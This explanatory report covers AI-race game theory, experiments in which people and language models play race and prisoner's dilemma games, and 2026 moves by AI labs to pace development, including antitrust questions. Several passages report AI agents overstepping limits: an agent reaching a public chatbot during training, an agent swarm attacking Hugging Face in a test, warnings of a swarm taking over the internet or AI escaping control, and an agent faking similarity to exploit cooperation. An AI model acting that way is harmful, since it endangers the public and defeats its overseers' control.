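Fudenberg and Koh's models are the only ones here in which firms can respond to each other during the race, which lets a threat or a visible slowdown support cooperation. However, they include just two firms. Gan's model and that of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues allow the number to vary, and in both, more competitors generally make the race riskier. In Gan's calibration, the chance of catastrophe is 53 per cent with two labs and 81 per cent with four. But Gan holds each lab's computing power fixed as labs are added, while Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues divide a fixed total among them.

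Most of the models also start with equal competitors. In the working paper *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023) found that a government could achieve any level of safety by giving one firm a subsidy large enough that it could afford both to win and to be careful. In *Racing to the Precipice*, a team with a larger lead can also take more precautions. A large lead has the opposite effect in Fudenberg and Koh's September model, because there is no finish line and pacing would require the leader to give up its advantage. Whether a dominant lab would be safer therefore depends on whether its lead lasts once it slows down.

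In both Fudenberg and Koh's model and Gan's, labs care only about their own profits, so the most a lab can lose in a catastrophe is its business. If labs also cared about harm to everyone else, they would be more willing to slow down. Gan's common rule also leaves out this harm, so a rule designed for society as a whole could be stricter.

The assumption that the labs agree about the risk is more doubtful. In Fudenberg and Koh's models, both firms know how the hazard depends on capability, and in the September model both can see the safety threshold. Real labs have no such measure of the risk. In Barrett and Dannenberg's experiment, groups usually avoided disaster when the threshold was known but always failed to when it was uncertain.

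Disagreement about the hazard could have a similar effect. Suppose in the September example one firm believes the effective hazard is 0.3 and the other believes it is 0.9. The first expects 0.43 from racing and 0.4 from pacing, so it will race whatever the other offers. Knowing this, the second firm will race too, even though it would prefer that both paced.

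## How people and language models play AI-race games and repeated dilemmas

In models of how AI labs compete, each lab works out its best response to its rivals. To see how people respond in practice, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026, *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*) had pairs of strangers play rival technology companies online for money.

In each round, both players choose between safe and unsafe development at the same time, then see each other's choice. Safe development moves a player forward by 1 step and unsafe development by 1.5. The players also earn points in each round:

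| | Column: safe | Column: unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Row: safe | 1, 1 | 0.6, 2.4 |
| Row: unsafe | 2.4, 0.6 | 2, 2 |

From the fifth round on, the race has a 20 per cent chance of ending after each round, so it lasts nine rounds on average. The player who is ahead at the end wins 100 points, and tied players get 50 each. A winner may then suffer a setback and lose everything, including the points from earlier rounds. The chance of a setback is a maximum risk, p, multiplied by the share of rounds in which the winner chose unsafe development. Tied players each face their own risk, and the loser faces none.

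### How the race creates a dilemma

In a single round of this game, a player scores more by choosing unsafe development, whatever the other player does. But if both choose it, they get 2 each, compared with 1 each if both choose safe development, so the round isn't a prisoner's dilemma.

The risk at the end changes this. Two players who always develop safely tie and get 50 + 9 × 1 = 59 points each on average. Two who always develop unsafely would get 50 + 9 × 2 = 68, but each keeps the points only with probability 1 − p, which makes the expected total 68(1 − p). Mutual safety is better for both when

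59 > 68(1 − p), or p > 9/68,

which is about 13 per cent.

If only one player always develops safely, that player loses the race with 5.4 points, and the other expects 121.6(1 − p). At a maximum risk of 60 per cent, the expected totals are:

| | Column: always safe | Column: always unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Row: always safe | 59, 59 | 5.4, 48.6 |
| Row: always unsafe | 48.6, 5.4 | 27.2, 27.2 |

This is a stag hunt, in which Row should develop safely only if it is at least 68 per cent sure that Column will too. If the maximum risk is 90 per cent, Row needs to be only 3 per cent sure.

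Players can also use strategies other than these two. Against someone who always develops safely, a player can choose unsafe development once and win by half a step. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 90 per cent, this brings a 10 per cent chance of a setback and an expected total of about 99 points. Unconditional safety is therefore not an equilibrium at any of the risks in the experiment. When Fernández Domingos and Han added tit-for-tat and a version that opens with an unsafe choice, ordinary tit-for-tat was an equilibrium only at 90 per cent. At 10 and 60 per cent, the only equilibria led to unsafe development in every round.

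### How people played the race

In the experiment, 340 people completed the game with a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 per cent. The winner's prize was worth £2. After the first round, participants chose unsafe development 64.0 per cent of the time when the maximum risk was 10 per cent, 55.8 per cent when it was 60 per cent, and 56.4 per cent when it was 90 per cent.

Before collecting data, the researchers predicted that people would be more careful at a 90 per cent risk than at 60 per cent. The difference was negligible, at about 0.03 standard deviations, even though the higher risk cuts the expected total for mutual unsafe play from 27.2 to 6.8. People's willingness to take risks in a separate gambling task didn't predict their choices either. Unsafe play was higher by about a third of a standard deviation in the 10 per cent version, which the researchers added later.

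They then looked for other patterns in the data, and the clearest was that people tended to match their rival. In one analysis, the odds of an unsafe choice were about 2.4 times as high after the rival had made one. But the link was weaker and just short of statistical significance in an analysis that allowed for lasting differences between pairs.

The evidence for the effect in the paper's title is more fragile. After a round in which both players had chosen safe development, each step a player was behind raised the odds of an unsafe choice by about a third. This result was barely significant (p = 0.048), and it was not significant (p = 0.113) when the analysis left out the player's first choice of the game. After a player's own unsafe choice, the estimated effect was in the opposite direction, and players who were ahead were more likely to choose unsafe development again. Falling behind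 may make people take more risks, but a new experiment would have to test this directly.

The risk in this game also falls only on the player who takes it, so a participant who expected a reckless rival could play safely and keep a few points. An AI catastrophe, however, could ruin a careful lab along with a reckless one. People might take fewer risks if others would share the harm, or more if they expected to lose everything anyway. The experiments on preventing a shared disaster include shared harm, but their players gain nothing by getting ahead of one another.

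### Language models in the same race

Language models are AI systems that learn from large amounts of text and respond to written instructions. In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2026) had seven of them play the same race game, with 30 games per model. The table compares how often five of the models and the human players chose unsafe development.

| Player | 10% maximum risk | 60% | 90% |
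|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100.0 | 80.1 | 69.9 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100.0 | 72.3 | 53.9 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 83.8 | 70.8 | 62.6 |
| People (after round 1) | 64.0 | 55.8 | 56.4 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 57.7 | 49.6 | 56.7 |
| GPT-5-nano | 12.3 | 15.1 | 14.5 |

The other two models, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5, chose unsafe development 22 and 33 per cent of the time, respectively, over the first five rounds. Opus 5 almost always did so at the lowest risk and almost never at the highest. This is also the better policy for two identical players, because mutual unsafe play is worth 61.2 to each at 10 per cent risk but only 6.8 at 90 per cent. It is unclear from the choices alone whether the model made this calculation.

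The models' play was much less varied than people's. Pham and colleagues grouped the first five rounds of all the games into eleven common patterns. People produced all eleven, while every Opus 5 game followed one of two patterns and 95 per cent of GPT-5-nano's games followed one of three. Some of this difference is unsurprising, because the human games came from different people and all of a model's games came from the same system. But a model can match the human average and still play differently. GPT-5.4-nano's average was close to the human one, yet about half of its games fitted none of the eleven patterns.

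The researchers also ran races with three, four and five players, using only the two small OpenAI models. GPT-5-nano chose unsafe development in 16, 27 and 22 per cent of decisions respectively, and GPT-5.4-nano in 84, 87 and 84 per cent. Neither model's rate rose or fell steadily as rivals were added, although the payoffs and instructions also changed with the number of players.

GPT-5-nano took more risks in last place (33 per cent) than in the lead (20 per cent). When the instructions described its company's executive as keen on risk, it took more risks in the lead (63 per cent) than in last place (50 per cent). This is probably because unsafe choices move a player forward, so frequent risk-takers end up in the lead.

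### Cooperation across providers and generations

In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games. Ten of the games were about cooperation, including four versions of the prisoner's dilemma. Most games lasted ten rounds, and the models knew this in advance. The table shows how often three of the models cooperated, as percentages.

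| Model | Overall | After the other cooperated | After the other defected | Last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 71.5 | 92.8 | 4.5 | 56.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 56.2 | 77.5 | 2.8 | 0 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 1.5 | 2.1 | 1.0 | under 2.7 |

The overall cooperation rates aren't strictly comparable because the models faced different opponents. Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro played only against fixed strategies, such as tit-for-tat and constant defection, while GPT-5 Nano also played against other models. Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro mostly cooperate with cooperators, so their rates depend on which opponents they met. The choice of opponents can't explain GPT-5 Nano's low rate, because it rarely cooperated even after the other player had cooperated.

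Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in more than half of its games up to round nine and in none at round ten. In the model of Kreps and colleagues, a rational player who builds a reputation for cooperating would do the same. Opus 4.6 usually cooperated even in the last round, so an opponent could safely exploit it then.

Cooperation also changed greatly between model generations. Among OpenAI's Mini models, it fell from 50.3 per cent in GPT-4o Mini to 38.5 in GPT-4.1 Mini and 6.3 in GPT-5 Mini. Among Google's Flash models, it rose from 8.3 per cent in Gemini 2.0 to 28.5 in Gemini 2.5 and 56.8 in Gemini 3. All six played under the same conditions. The decline doesn't extend to every newer OpenAI model. The larger GPT-5.4 cooperated 48.4 per cent of the time, though only against fixed strategies.

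### Reputation and similarity

A model's cooperation also depends on what it is told about the other player beforehand. In *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (de Melo, Feng and colleagues, 2026), models played 20-round prisoner's dilemmas against scripted partners. Before each game, the model was told that its partner was cooperative or competitive, or was told nothing about it. The partner played either an extortionate strategy, like the ones Press and Dyson described, or a generous one.

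In the first study, Claude 3.5, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o each played 702 games. On average, they cooperated 58.5 per cent of the time with partners who had a good reputation and 33.4 per cent with those who had a bad one. The partner's actual strategy mattered more than its reputation. The models also cooperated more when pictures of the partner's facial expressions suggested cooperative intentions (54.6 per cent) than when they suggested competitive ones (43.6 per cent). GPT-4o relied especially on the stated reputation, which could make it easy to mislead. Newer models (Claude 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2) based their choices mainly on strategy and reputation.

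Two AI agents may also know that they run on similar models. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) told nine models how similar they were to the other player in a single-round prisoner's dilemma, using a score from 0 to 100 per cent. Without a score, every model except GPT-4o almost always defected. Six models always defected at 0 per cent and always cooperated at 100, reaching full cooperation at scores between 60 and 80.

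Their written reasoning suggests this happened because some models treated the score as the probability that the other player would make the same choice. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, suppose a model assumes the other player will copy its choice with probability s and otherwise defect. Cooperating is then worth 3s and defecting 1, so the model should cooperate if s is above 1/3. If it assumes that a player who doesn't copy it will do the opposite, it should cooperate only if s is above 5/7.

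This reasoning is controversial because one player's choice doesn't cause the other's. GPT-5.4 mini tended to treat the other player as independent and defected at every similarity score. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most often at 80 per cent similarity, in 70 per cent of trials, and stopped cooperating at higher scores.

Similarity was much less effective with more than two players. It may also be easy to abuse, since Kundu and colleagues found that the Gemini and Claude models responded even to scores that were random noise. An agent that could inflate its score might gain another's cooperation and then defect.

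### What the games can show about companies and AI agents

The race experiment gives some reason to expect companies to match a rival's risky behaviour, but its participants were strangers who couldn't talk and had only a few pounds at stake. Lab leaders can negotiate, hire auditors and take months over a decision. Communication alone changed the outcome in the group experiment by Boczoń and colleagues.

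Results from language models are weaker evidence about companies, because the models differ so much from people and from one another. The results are more relevant to AI agents that negotiate or buy things for their owners, since an owner might use one of the tested models. Even then, the owner's instructions may matter more than how the model plays by default. When Pham and colleagues changed the description of the company's executive from very cautious to very keen on risk, unsafe play rose by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model.

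Small changes in wording can also affect play. The researchers gave the race eight different background stories and replaced "safe" and "unsafe" with the letters P and Q. The rules stayed the same, but the rate of unsafe play by Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, differed by up to 34 percentage points between stories. The stories made a difference only when P meant "safe", not when Q did.

Qwen2.5-7B also had trouble following the game. It recalled the rules correctly 97 per cent of the time, but updated the state of the race correctly only 22 per cent of the time and calculated expected payoffs correctly only 17 per cent. More capable models may do better, but the researchers ran these tests only on Qwen2.5-7B.

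Models may have learned the standard answers to the prisoner's dilemma from textbooks. Affonso used neutral labels such as "Option J", but a model could still recognise the payoffs. De Melo and colleagues tested for pattern-matching with a "harmony game", in which cooperating is always the best choice. The newer models cooperated almost every time, while the older ones showed signs of applying familiar patterns without understanding the payoffs. This makes it less likely that the newer models were simply reciting answers, but the harmony game is still a short game with a clear payoff table. An agent negotiating a contract would have to work out what counts as cooperation, what each side stands to gain and whether the two sides will deal with each other again.

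## What AI labs have done to restrain themselves and one another

In 2026, the heads of several leading AI labs each said publicly that the industry should develop AI more slowly, and two labs unilaterally delayed some of their own training. By early December, the labs had signed one voluntary accord, but none had announced an enforceable agreement with a rival to slow down.

### Delays that each lab chose for itself

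In September, OpenAI paused the training and testing of its most capable models to work on safety and security. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) cites reporting that links the pause to a series of security incidents. In one, an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks on its own) got access to a public chatbot during a training task. By late November, OpenAI had released new models, Astra 6.2 and Sol 6.2, according to the newsletter thezvi.

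On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had moved the pretraining of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Pretraining is the first and most expensive stage of training, when a model learns its general abilities from a very large amount of data. Amodei said that no security incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if safety progress was unsatisfactory in January, as WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports. Smaller-scale research continues and will make up for part of the lost time.

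Anthropic also adopted a rule that, for 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model for research meant to make future models more capable. Safety and security work is still allowed. Amodei presents these measures as experiments rather than permanent commitments, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*.

### Calls to slow down together

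In June, Anthropic said it expected to slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same (Felstead, 2026, *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*). This condition protects Anthropic from cooperating alone, but it also lets a single unwilling rival prevent the pause.

In July, employees of several labs published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". According to Fortune (2026), they wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop these tools. By 28 July, the letter had 1,134 signatories, about three-quarters of them from Anthropic and OpenAI. The signatories included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

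On 12 September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that labs must improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a test in July. He proposed putting outside evaluators inside each lab, then coordinating among labs in democratic countries, and finally coordinating with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for anyone else.

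Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX backed the call on the same day, according to the law firm Holland & Knight. Republic World's *'I Love Technology but I Love People More'* reports that Altman also supported giving independent evaluators access to AI systems.

Amodei made his 30 November announcement in a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). A few hours later, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published *People must remain in control of the future*. Both statements call for common rules, but *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (UA.News, 2026) points out that they differ most on enforcement.

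| | Amodei | Altman and Brockman |
|---|---|---|
| What the rules would limit | Training or deploying models above set capability thresholds without matching safety improvements | How far AI may surpass human capabilities |
| Who or what sets the thresholds | A qualified government agency | Shared industry standards, based on a measure of how well models predict text and on other tests |
| Limit on AI building its successor | A wait of 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model can help build the next | No specific waiting period |
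| Enforcement | Regulators could block training, internal use or release | Left open |

These statements bind nobody, but they may still help, as non-binding messages did in Boczoń and colleagues' experiment when the incentives already favoured cooperation.

### What the companies have signed

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement of 29 September, comes closest to a joint commitment. Its signatories are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. CNA (2026) reported that they met members of the administration's AI task force on 3 December and set dates for some of the accord's measures. By 31 December, each company is to form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum standards for internal controls and aims to have an independent board committee meet to review its compliance. None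 of these milestones limits how fast a company may develop AI.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have also discussed an industry standards body. The talks began before Amodei's September essay, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. The Information reported in *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* that the companies planned to create the body without government oversight and hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. Such a body could make the labs' safety practices easier to compare, but it would have only the powers its members gave it. OpenAI has separately called for national and international standards, with common measurements and incident reporting, in *Building standards for the next phase of AI*.

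### The value of winning outright

Labs won't keep a bargain if each would rather win outright than go on competing. OpenAI says developers should continue to compete while agreeing on safety standards, so that no single company dominates. But a company without a decisive lead has reason to say this regardless of what it would do if it gained one.

The labs' conduct is better evidence, although it shows only what small sacrifices they will make. Amodei says that American labs are rarely more than a few months apart, so six weeks can be a large part of a lead. If Gan's assumption about the value of a head start is right, losing six weeks would lower a lab's chance of beating an equal rival from 50 to about 47 per cent. Anthropic also held back its Mythos model from February to June, and Amodei later said that it had probably lost much of a several-month lead by doing so, according to the critical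 blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* by Tech Trenches.

Anthropic nevertheless kept selling new products, releasing Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after the September essay and new versions of two other models on 9 November. Its shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day it announced the pretraining delay, but this is weak evidence that investors welcomed the delay, because index funds had to buy the shares that day as MSCI was adding them to its global indexes.

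Even a lab that cared only about safety might want to lead. Amodei argues that a leading company is better able to get others to adopt responsible practices, though he admits that being ahead also accelerates the field. If several labs reason this way, their shared concern for safety gives each a motive to race.

Winning would be worth much more if a lab could use its best model to build a better one, and so make a short lead permanent. Amodei's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days would make this harder, reducing the reward for getting ahead, and would also give safety researchers more time.

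### What rivals can see

Labs can test one another's released models, but they can't see when a rival starts a training run. OpenAI says it had to decide on its September pause without knowing whether other labs applied comparable standards. Altman argues in Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover* that labs should know more about one another's development practices.

Anthropic's delay is hard to verify for the same reason. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside the company saw the original start date or will see the new one, and that Anthropic alone decides when its safety work is good enough. The best outside evidence is the prospectus Anthropic filed on 26 October, before its stock-market listing, which mentioned a decision to delay pretraining for "more than a month". The delay is probably real, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, but Anthropic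 had told investors about it a month before the announcement.

Embedded evaluators could give rivals better information about one another. Amodei wants outside teams to have ongoing access to labs, like an employee's, so that they can report incidents and check whether the labs keep their commitments. He compares them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Such access could reveal how fast a lab is progressing. After studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff, METR estimated that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier.

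In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi says that labs have let evaluators in but haven't given them the full employee-like access they promised, partly to protect their intellectual property. Evaluators also need to report quickly, because a long delay can make secret racing worthwhile in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

OpenAI has published how its models' perplexity has improved over time and has asked other labs to do the same. Perplexity is a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of a text, and lower values are better. For example, a model that gives each correct piece a probability of 1/4 has a perplexity of 4. Regular figures from every lab would give a rough idea of how far each had got with pretraining.

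But the figures are hard to compare across labs, because they depend on the test text and how each lab divides it. Suppose two models give a passage the same probability, but one lab splits it into 100 pieces and the other into 200. If the first model's perplexity is 16, the second's is 4, because 16¹⁰⁰ = 4²⁰⁰. Pachocki acknowledges that comparing labs is a problem and that perplexity misses improvements from methods such as step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also can't verify OpenAI's figures, because they come from its internal code.

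A lab could also withhold its best result. Embedded evaluators could solve much of this by running the same test in every lab, so the two proposals would be more useful together than apart.

### What would follow a breach

If a lab broke a pacing agreement, its rivals would probably start racing too. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the threat of this response can deter labs from racing, but carrying it out would increase the danger for everyone.

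Labs can also lose staff and customers. Amodei says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and that those companies then take more interest in those practices. thezvi likes this but worries that candidates may praise a practice mainly to fit in at Anthropic, which would mislead other companies about how much it matters. Recruits can't reward or punish practices they can't see, so this pressure does little to deter a secret training run.

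A company that missed one of the White House accord's dates would mainly risk embarrassment, but governments have stronger tools. In mid-2026, Anthropic suspended two models for several weeks to comply with American export controls, and officials forced OpenAI to delay the full release of GPT-5.6. Fortune describes these interventions as opaque and governed by few rules, but they show that the US government can hold back a model. Amodei's proposed law would also let regulators block training and internal use, which matters if a model can be dangerous before its release.

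The labs haven't yet agreed on any limit, so Anthropic can end its delay without breaking a promise to a rival. It also decides for itself which work counts as safety research under the 14-day rule. The advantage of such small steps is that they limit a lab's risk. Like Schelling's donors paying in instalments, a lab that delays by six weeks risks only those six weeks on its rivals' response.

### Developers outside the arrangement

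No Chinese developer has signed the White House accord or belongs to the reported group planning a standards body. Amodei hopes that slowing down could give safety researchers an extra year or two, but he says American labs are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. That lead is too short to provide the extra time, so the plan needs either Chinese restraint or some way to keep Chinese labs behind.

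A six-week delay uses up nearly a quarter of a six-month lead. If a 90-day wait after each major model delayed the next one by 90 days, two waits could use up the whole lead. The actual loss would probably be smaller because labs could continue some research with older models.

Amodei would combine domestic rules with export controls on chips and limits on China's remote access to data centres. He also wants the United States to seek cooperation with China on AI safety, and he welcomes the White House's steps towards a hotline for reporting incidents. thezvi thinks the American lead is larger than Amodei suggests, especially if the worry is that Chinese labs would go on to advance the frontier themselves. If so, American labs can be more cautious, but nobody can measure the lead precisely.

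### Disagreement about the danger

The labs' leaders agree that AI could be very dangerous, but not on how dangerous it is or what the main problem is. Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risks very small. He warned in September that without those choices, a swarm like the one in July might be able to use a network of hijacked computers to take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months.

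Altman and Brockman worry more that AI could become far too capable for people to understand. They argue that even a system designed to follow human intentions could then escape control. A lab that trusted its methods for making AI follow human intentions might therefore see no reason to respect a limit that OpenAI considered essential. Some employees think OpenAI and Anthropic are both far too optimistic. Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had also worked at OpenAI, resigned and accused the two companies of gambling with people's lives.

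The labs also have not agreed on where the danger begins. Amodei's essay gives no values for the thresholds in his proposed law. OpenAI wants the first threshold to depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. On 22 November, Pachocki called for labs to agree on the monitoring improvements they need before each threshold, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026).

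Uncertainty about where the danger begins undermined cooperation in Barrett and Dannenberg's experiment. A regulator could set a definite limit for labs even if nobody knew the true threshold. But the regulator would have to penalise labs for crossing that limit, because a lab that thought it too cautious would have no other reason to stop.

### Why antitrust law applies

Antitrust law forbids competitors from agreeing to limit what they sell, as cartels do. An agreement to develop AI more slowly would be similar because rivals would jointly delay products that customers want, even if their purpose was to prevent a catastrophe.

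The main American antitrust rule is Section 1 of the Sherman Act, which prohibits agreements in restraint of trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the "rule of reason", under which they weigh the benefits to competition against the harms. They treat a few kinds, including price-fixing and plain restrictions on output, as illegal "per se", without considering the reasons for them. The law firm Holland & Knight argues that the legality of a pacing agreement would depend on which test a court applied, because a safety justification is unlikely to save an agreement that the court treats as a plain output restriction.

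Safety might not be an acceptable defence even under the rule of reason. In 1978, an engineering association defended its ban on competitive bidding before the Supreme Court by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous work. The court rejected that argument as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient about AI, because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall largely on people outside the market.

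The legal risk increases with the strength of the commitment. Felstead illustrates this with a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, in which a lab pauses work on a model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities, and other labs pause work on similar models. If each lab decides for itself whether to pause, the risk is low because there is no agreement. It is higher if each lab signs a contract with the same auditor, and higher still if the labs sign a formal agreement with one another.

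Monitoring and penalties help to sustain an agreement, according to the theory of repeated games, but they would also help a plaintiff prove that the agreement existed.

In September, a lawsuit centred on paying subscribers' interests accused Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI of coordinating to slow AI development, according to AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). On Felstead's account of the law, the case should depend on whether the companies made an agreement, since each is free to slow down alone.

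### Whether labs need an exemption

Supporters of an antitrust exemption argue that legal uncertainty can deter useful cooperation even if a court would eventually allow it. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, extends this concern to joint safety testing and information sharing. A lab that lost an antitrust case could owe three times the damages, and it might spend years in court even if it won. Existing legal protection for joint research would cover only part of a pacing agreement. Amodei has suggested that some coordination would need government mediation or antitrust waivers.

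Most of the antitrust experts consulted for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption. One pointed to a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another feared Congress would write rules that technology would soon make obsolete. Several thought existing law could distinguish genuine safety cooperation from collusion, although many wanted guidance from the antitrust agencies, such as letters assessing particular proposals. Fudenberg and Koh's finding that the most profitable cooperation may not be the safest partly supports this caution.

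Guidance would probably be enough for joint testing and common measurements. It would help less with a binding agreement to slow down, because state attorneys general don't have to follow federal enforcement policy, and private plaintiffs can bring their own cases. Felstead would prefer a law requiring labs to stop at specified capability thresholds. A company that obeys a legal duty isn't conspiring with its rivals, so most of the antitrust problem would disappear. He considers such a law unlikely in the near term.

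### Who would benefit from the rules

Critics suspect Anthropic of seeking regulatory capture, meaning rules that would protect its own position. In October 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused the company of pursuing this through "fear-mongering". Albergotti (2025) replied in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* that Anthropic's leaders sincerely believe what they say about the risks. Even if they do, the rules they propose could still favour the company.

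Suspicion of regulatory capture grew in October 2026, when a draft bill that Anthropic had been promoting in Congress leaked. An Anthropic lobbyist promised to revise the draft, including the part on whether federal rules would override state laws. The economist Alex Tabarrok doubts the charge, because he thinks real capture happens slowly and mostly out of public view, whereas people are debating AI regulation openly.

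The design of the rules determines whether they would protect incumbents. Amodei's law would apply only to frontier companies, so it would spare small start-ups. Audits and embedded evaluators would still take a larger share of revenue from a new frontier company than from an established one. Capability thresholds could instead hurt the leader, since it would reach them first and its rivals could catch up while it waited.

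Slowing down also delays whatever good AI can do, which is one of Amodei's reasons for rejecting a complete halt. He believes AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years, and his own father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. A delay of six weeks does much less harm than one of several years, but any delay harms the people an earlier cure would have helped, whether or not it prevents a disaster.

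Many critics and supporters of the labs agree that voluntary restraint isn't enough. Amodei argues that safety rules should be compulsory, as they are for aircraft and medicines, because one company that refuses to comply could endanger the public. thezvi agrees but doubts that required reports and audits would do much, since a company could meet the requirements without changing its behaviour. An American law could bind every lab in the United States if regulators had the power to inspect and stop them, but restraining Chinese labs would still require an agreement with China or effective controls on their access to chips.
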